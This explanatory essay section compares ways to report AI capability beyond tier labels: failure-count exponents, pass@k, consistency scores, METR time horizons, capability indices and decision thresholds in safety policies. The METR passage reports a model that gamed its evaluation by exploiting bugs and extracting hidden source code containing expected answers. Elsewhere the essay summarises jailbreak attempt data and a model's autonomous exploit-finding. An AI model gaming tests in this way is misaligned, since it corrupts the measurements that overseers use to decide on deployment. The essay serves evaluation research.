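An evaluator who distrusts tiers can publish the exponent itself or measure something else. Only publishing the exponent responds directly to labels like the Survival Game's. The other measures serve different purposes, such as comparing models that write code, judging whether a model is dependable enough to use, or expressing progress in units that outsiders understand. Each of these measures keeps information that a tier discards but also has its own threshold.

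### The exponent with a sensitivity table

The smallest change is to publish the exponent with its confidence interval, the fitting window and the estimation method. The evaluator can then add a sensitivity table showing the estimates under other reasonable choices of window and method.

The table below does this for the earlier example with evenly spread success rates and a tail exponent of exactly 2, tested on 10,000 tasks. The figures are what maximum likelihood would give on average.

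| Choice | Counts used | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window from 10 to 100 | 811 | 1.88 | 1.77–1.99 |
| Window from 5 to 50 | 1,474 | 1.77 | 1.69–1.85 |
| Window from 20 to 200 | 427 | 1.94 | 1.78–2.10 |
| All counts of 10 or more | 909 | 1.93 | 1.87–1.99 |
| Window from 10 to 100, without the hardest 1% of tasks | 779 | 1.96 | 1.84–2.07 |

All five estimates put the system at the Limited Level, but the table shows how close it is to the boundary. The interval in the first row doesn't include the true exponent of 2 because it doesn't account for the bend in the distribution at small counts. The bend is visible in the next two rows, where the estimate rises as the window moves to the right.

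The last row gives a reason to be cautious about the exponent itself, because removing the hardest 1% of tasks makes the mean failure count finite but raises the estimated exponent only from 1.88 to 1.96.

The evaluator still decides which rows to include and could leave out inconvenient ones, so it would help to choose the rows before running the test. She should also report the share of tasks solved on the first attempt (50% in this case), which no exponent shows.

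### Success within a budget

Most users can afford only a certain number of attempts, and pass@k tells them what share of tasks the system would solve within that number. If the system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. For example, if two of six answers are right, only one of the 15 ways to choose four answers misses both, so pass@4 is 14/15, or 93%. The evaluator then averages over the tasks.

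A related measure is the mean failure count capped at k. The evaluator stops after k failures and records k for any task that is still unsolved. The capped mean follows directly from the pass@k curve:

capped mean = (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + … + (1 − pass@k)

This works because a system fails for the j-th time on exactly the tasks still unsolved after j attempts. If every wrong attempt costs the same, multiplying the capped mean by that cost gives the average amount wasted per task.

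Cedar and Maple are two more hypothetical assistants. Cedar has a 90% chance of success per attempt on nine tenths of its tasks and a 0.1% chance on the rest. Maple has a 30% chance on every task.

| Budget (k) | Cedar, pass@k | Maple, pass@k | Cedar, capped mean | Maple, capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 30.0% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 90.0% | 83.2% | 0.60 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 90.1% | 97.2% | 1.09 | 2.27 |
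| 100 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 9.61 | 2.33 |

Maple solves more tasks than Cedar with a budget of at least 7 attempts, but it wastes fewer attempts only with a budget of at least 23. For budgets from 7 to 22 attempts, the better choice depends on whether an unsolved task is worse than a few extra failures.

The Survival Game's levels can't show that the better system depends on how many attempts a user can make. A fit to the counts between 10 and 100 would put Cedar at the Limited Level and Maple at the Autonomous Level, although Cedar is better for anyone who can make only five attempts.

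Both measures use a threshold, k, but an evaluator can avoid choosing one by publishing the whole curve, up to the number of attempts she made. Both also assume that someone can recognize a correct answer.

The curve is useful even when it does not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker varies a harmful request until a model complies. For most of the models, the share of the 159 requests that had not yet succeeded fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. For one version of Llama 3, it fell faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts. That model has no exponent to report, but its curve still shows how quickly its defenses fail.

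The budget can also be time. For ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), five models worked on 134 long tasks for 12 hours each, and the researchers tracked each model's best score so far. Averaged over the tasks, the scores closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is the steepness. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining hours with a typical error below one point out of 100.

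The ceiling is less certain than this suggests. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390. Formulas that give similar results over 12 hours can still imply different ceilings. *EdgeBench* also found that models did better when they built on their earlier experience than when they restarted independently. Since pass@k usually assumes fresh attempts, it can understate what a system would achieve with the same resources.

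### Consistency over repeated tries

A failure count stops at the first success, so it can't show whether the system would succeed again. Suppose one system has a 97% chance of success on every task, while another solves the same 97% of tasks every time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 97%. If each gets four tries per task, the first solves almost every task at least once, but succeeds on all four tries for only 89% of them. The second scores 97% on both measures.

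Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

*Humanity's First Exam* applies this measure to groups of four similar prompts, made up of a seed and three variants with different names, wording or images. Each model answers every prompt six times. The strictest score is the probability that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all correct.

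The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score (63.0% compared with 92.4%).

If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, the top five models would have averaged about 60% on the strict score. They did better because their errors clustered on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts it got right only sometimes. A user can work around the first kind of failure by learning which questions to avoid, but the second kind is harder to predict.

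The strict score depends on several choices. The numbers of tries and versions, four each, are arbitrary, and increasing either would lower every score that isn't already perfect. Refusals count as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% with low reasoning effort and 80.5% with high.

The researchers also kept only prompts that had caused at least one error in a panel of earlier models. The scores therefore cover only prompts known to cause errors, and consistency on easy questions is probably higher. There is no human score for comparison because no person answered the same question repeatedly.

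### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced this measure to express AI capabilities in human terms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of their successful completion times. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
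2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task: ln(p/(1−p)) = a − β · log₂ t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of two hours therefore refers to the time a person needs. The system itself is usually much faster.

A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

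Unlike a tier, the horizon shows how far apart two systems are, in units people understand. But it uses only the chance of success on one attempt, so it contains no information about retries.

#### Choosing 80% instead of 50%

The success rate is a cut point, and changing it makes a large difference. As tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. The curve implies

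T₈₀ = T₅₀ / 2^(ln 4/β)

so GPT-5's figures correspond to a β of about 0.56. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. The choice between them therefore affects estimates of what a model can do today much more than estimates of how quickly models are improving.

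The choice, like the list lengths in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, can change the order of the models only if their curves have different slopes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's standard method with a version that gives every model the same slope, β. The shared-slope version predicted results on new tasks better by 11 of 12 measures, which suggests that the order depends little on the choice.

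#### Current figures and their sensitivity

METR published a sensitivity table of its own when it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. These are some of the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
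| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's time-horizon estimates fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random variation, and less to the software.

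Later models soon became too capable for the new task collection as well. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

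Scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs or broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours with these runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Excluding these runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

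The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. The rate still depends on the tasks, as the change from 165 to 131 days shows.

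#### The dispute over the trend

METR fits an exponential curve to the horizons over time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to data that ended in November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

This comparison favors the S-curve because errors are measured in minutes, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. A ten-minute error then counts the same for a three-minute horizon as for a three-hour one, so the result depends largely on the most recent models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves were fitted to optimize different things, and they present theirs as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

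Later models have ruled out this S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling when its growth starts to slow. In mid-2025 the longest horizons were around 100 minutes, so a curve that started to slow then would have a ceiling of a little over three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. METR argues that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

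Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. In this model, growth in reasoning starts to slow in June 2026. The November figures show no slowdown, but one may not have been detectable that early.

*How to game the METR plot* raises another objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the method. Suppose a benchmark groups its tasks by length into one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on, with the same number of tasks in each group. If each new model solves all the tasks in one more group than the last, the horizon doubles each time, so it grows exponentially even though the number of solved tasks grows linearly.

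This is a good reason not to read too much into the word "exponential". But it doesn't explain why progress has been so steady, because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the horizon estimates don't use release dates.

Nguyen and Fithian's own criticism is that equal ratios of human time don't represent equal progress. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same could happen with longer tasks, where there is far less data.

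### Capability indices and item response theory

Researchers can also estimate difficulty from the results alone, without timing any people. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

ln(p/(1−p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, p is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, p is 27%. Many versions add a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers better than others.

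The main advantage is that systems don't all have to take the same test. Suppose system Z scores 50% on one benchmark and 27% on another, so the second is one unit harder. System X scores 73% on the first and system Y scores 73% on the second. Y is then one unit more able than X, even though X and Y took different benchmarks.

The formula depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change its results, and someone has to set the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks in this way and sets GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives scores of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that the calibration used about 165 models.

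They used the index to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. Among 12,668 papers, the median gap between the models tested and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points, which is larger than the gap between those two Claude models. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. A three-tier system couldn't have measured either gap, but the difference between them shows that a precise scale doesn't make up for missing information about the tests.

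Unlike an hour of human work, a point on the index has no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks. The two approaches may still be similar. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated Rasch abilities from METR's data and rescaled them, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore work better as a general ability scale than as a measure of hours.

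A single scale also requires that everyone find roughly the same questions hard, and people and AI models don't. *Humanity's First Exam* compared the two across 19 kinds of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. An index fitted to people and models together would describe both badly. Even among models, one number can't show that a system is strong in one area and weak in another.

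Indices are popular for measuring the speed of progress. Epoch AI found acceleration on three continuous measures, but warned that they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index, AECI, had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check METR's broader conclusions about AI-driven acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

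Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. If three successive models have Rasch abilities of 1, 2 and 3, their progress is steady on that scale. But their odds of solving a task of difficulty 0 are 2.7, 7.4 and 20 to one, which looks like acceleration. People can also still add a cut point to an index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a cut point in Anthropic's safety policy, set at twice the earlier rate of progress.

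### Profiles of several abilities

A profile gives a separate score for each ability. *Humanity's First Exam* comes close to a profile by reporting the strict consistency score for four groups of tasks. The table shows six of the paper's 18 models.

| Model | All tasks | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
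| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 71.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.4% | 86.6% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.6% | 30.0% | 52.2% | 9.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 18.6% | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

GPT-6 Luna scores higher overall than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but much lower in mathematics, so someone who needs a model only for simple calculations would pick the wrong one by relying on the overall score. That score also depends on the mix of tasks, since 51 of the 136 groups of prompts test vision and only 18 test reasoning and language.

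Dividing the results leaves less data for each score. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra are almost tied overall but differ by about 15 points in reasoning and language. The intervals there run from 72% to 100% for Argon and from 52% to 93% for Terra, so the difference between their profiles could easily be due to chance.

The weaknesses a profile can reveal depend on its categories. *EdgeBench* divides its tasks into six families, from scientific problems to games, and excludes tasks whose difficulty is mainly visual. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. A system's greatest weakness on *Humanity's First Exam* would therefore barely appear in its *EdgeBench* profile.

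METR's time horizons also vary by subject, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment, and the time horizon for software does not indicate how models performed on two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

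## When a decision still needs a category

Continuous measures keep more information than tiers, but releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to turn the measurement into a yes or a no. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start from this fact in their advice on safety testing. They warn that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release. A test that is too strict holds back useful models, and people may then stop trusting it when a real danger appears.

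### The case for tiers

Laws also need a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as Toh and Jain (2026) mention in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A model slightly above that threshold is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it, but without a threshold nobody would know who has to comply.

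Labels are also easier to discuss than exponents. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels meant to give researchers and policymakers a common language, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

The best argument for tiers is that people can agree on them before they know the result. A company that has already built a model and seen it score 2.9 on a scale that requires 3 will easily find reasons why 2.9 is good enough. Gekker and colleagues therefore want experts to settle thresholds while designing the test.

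Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its first safety policy, from 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company built better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to do so, though this is the company's assessment of its own policy.

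A company can still rewrite its thresholds, but if they are published, outsiders can see when they change. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. A rewrite can make the rules stricter, and OpenAI was adding costly monitoring at the time.

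### Letting the costs set the cut point

None of this favors any particular cut point. The values 2 and 3 come from a property of the distribution, so they are the same for a spelling checker and for software that runs a power station. A cut point can instead be based on the consequences of the decision.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to repair faults in its software, and an automatic test recognizes a successful repair. If the system fails 100 times or more on one fault, the company misses a deadline and loses $5,000. An engineer on duty would prevent this, at a cost of $5 per fault. If the failure counts follow a continuous power law that starts at 1, the share of faults with at least 100 failures is 100^(−(α−1)). The engineer is worth the money as long as

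5,000 · 100^(−(α−1)) > 5

The two sides are equal at α = 2.5. In general, for a loss H, a supervision cost s and a deadline of k failures, the break-even exponent is

α₀ = 1 + ln(H/s) / ln k

With a loss of $500 the cut point would be 2, and with a loss of $50,000 it would be 3. The Survival Game's cut points can be right for a particular decision, but only by coincidence. A loss of $5,000 would also give a cut point of 2 if the deadline came after 1,000 failures instead of 100, or if the deadline stayed at 100 but the system repaired 90% of faults on the first attempt and the power law described only the rest.

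### Uncertainty and the undecided zone

The manager has only an estimate of the exponent, and her two possible mistakes aren't equally expensive. If she leaves a system unsupervised and its true exponent is 2.3, missed deadlines cost $12.56 per fault, which is $7.56 more than the engineer would have cost. If she pays the engineer to supervise a system whose true exponent is 2.7, she wastes only $3.01 per fault, because missed deadlines would have cost $1.99.

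An uncertain estimate should therefore have to clear a higher bar. If the true exponent follows a bell curve around the estimate, with a standard deviation of σ, the cut point rises by

(ln k) · σ² / 2

For k = 100 and σ = 0.2, it moves from 2.5 to 2.59.

She can also postpone the decision and test further. Suppose a test that reveals the true exponent costs 50 cents per fault, or $50,000 for a system that will handle 100,000 faults. The test is worth buying if the average cost of error from deciding now is more than 50 cents per fault. At an estimate of 2.59 with σ = 0.2, that cost is about $1.77 whichever option she picks, so the test is worth buying. At an estimate of 2.9, the average cost of error from trusting the system is about 6 cents, so she should trust it without testing.

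| Failure counts in the fit | Standard error | Cut point if she must decide now | Estimates that justify the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 2.26 to 2.93 |
| 56 | 0.20 | 2.59 | 2.37 to 2.72 |
| 225 | 0.10 | 2.52 | 2.47 to 2.56 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 2.51 | none |

The last column shows the undecided zone, whose width depends on the costs and the amount of data. With 900 counts the zone disappears, because even at the cut point a wrong choice costs only 46 cents on average. A real test would leave some uncertainty, so it would be worth less and the zones narrower.

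Missed deadlines are too rare to count directly in a sample of 225 faults. At the break-even point, only one fault in 1,000 leads to a missed deadline, so the sample would contain none about 80% of the time. The exponent fitted to the same 225 counts would give the share of missed deadlines to within a factor of about 1.6 (one standard error). This requires the power law to hold only as far as 100 failures, but if the counts depart from it before then, the estimate can be badly wrong.

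### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers and their advisers also try to base thresholds on harm, though nobody can put a cost on a biological attack as they can on a missed deadline. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating the likelihood and severity of possible harms, then leaving a margin of safety. They concede that for rare catastrophes such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a single cutoff. Capability is often used in place of risk, and they call it an imperfect proxy. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. This is the same adjustment as the manager's higher bar, but without a formula.

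Gekker and colleagues work backwards from the decision. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the infrastructure they work for. The dangerous capability is moving through a computer network from the inside, and a possible threshold is doing so with a high probability of evading standard security software. They require a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure and closely tied to the threat. Experts who see the results should also be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

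The last requirement is hard to meet, even for the company that wrote the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes most of its thresholds in words. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

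The threshold for automated AI research is more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years did before, so a ninefold gain per year would have to become about 81-fold.

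Even with these numbers, someone has to judge what caused the speedup and what the rate of progress would otherwise have been. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that a constant overall rate of progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

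Anthropic has also moved away from tiers while keeping thresholds. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each next level in advance because, it said, capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. Its current policy asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of setting fixed lists of safeguards for future levels, which Anthropic found too rigid. This is more flexible, but it protects less against bending the rules afterwards because developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, as Anthropic acknowledges.

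Undecided zones occur in practice too. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. More testing didn't settle the matter, because laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic adds that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

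OpenAI resolved its undecided case faster, in 25 days. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, the company paused some work on the model, isolated its test environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools while testing continued. OpenAI could choose these precautions without knowing whether Critical was the right label. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that the model met the threshold because it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

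### When the highest tier decides

Toh and Jain propose three tiers that determine who may use a system. Tier 1 is for learning and open to everyone, Tier 2 is for research and development by registered users, and Tier 3 is for frontier systems that only vetted organizations may use. An assessor gives the system a tier on each of four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four decides:

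T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A homework tutor of modest ability that could create other agents and change its own deployment would therefore probably fall in Tier 3. Averaging would have hidden the danger, because the tutor's modest ability would have lowered the average.

This rule produces more false alarms. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 2 on all four axes, and each assessment has an independent 10% chance of coming out one tier too high. The chance that the system lands in Tier 3 is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. That rate is acceptable if wrongly trusting a system is much worse than wrongly restricting it, but it rises with each additional axis.

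Toh and Jain would also give a system that hasn't yet been shown to be safe the narrowest access within its tier, or place it provisionally in the next tier up. Their formula derives the permitted breadth of access from a maximum risk that a regulator would set. A cost-based threshold would go there, but they give no value for the maximum and no way to calculate the risk.

### Levels based on comparison with people

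In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues from Google DeepMind call a system "Competent" at a task if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They did not base these thresholds on the shape of a distribution or the consequences of a decision.

These levels are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Suppose that 2% of that sample can read Finnish, and a system reads it better than a tenth of those readers. The system is at the 10th percentile of skilled adults, well below Competent, but it beats 98.2% of the whole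 sample, which puts it just below Virtuoso.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, but they don't specify which tasks or what share of them. They also divide systems only into "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this division and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

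"Levels of AGI" separates capability from autonomy. Its second scale, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", describes how people use a system. Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that people may still choose less of it. For example, a system that outperforms 99% of translators might translate restaurant menus alone and peace treaties under supervision. The Survival Game doesn't allow for that choice, because reaching the exponent for its Autonomous Level counts as permission to work alone.

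### What an exponent would have to show

Before an exponent can justify such permission, someone would have to show that it predicts harm or safe unsupervised work. A researcher could take systems with similar first-attempt accuracy but different exponents, have them do the same work under supervision, and record how often the supervisor has to step in and how much damage she prevents. If systems with higher exponents need no less help, the exponent shouldn't affect the decision. Zhan and colleagues didn't run such an experiment.

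Refitting the exponent with another reasonable window or estimator, on a fresh sample of tasks, or without a few questionable tasks also shouldn't turn a "yes" into a "no". The lognormal system would fail this requirement, because its exponent rose from 1.86 to 3.01 as the window moved. Strong systems produce few long runs of failure to fit, so the undecided zone is widest for the systems that people most want to leave unsupervised.

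Finally, the evaluator needs to write a rule for borderline cases before the test. It should specify which estimates count as undecided, which restrictions apply in the meantime, and when someone has to make a final decision. For example, with 56 failure counts, the software company could keep the engineer on duty for another month if the estimate is from 2.37 to 2.72, while the system repairs more faults. The manager would then refit the exponent and decide using the cut point for the larger sample.
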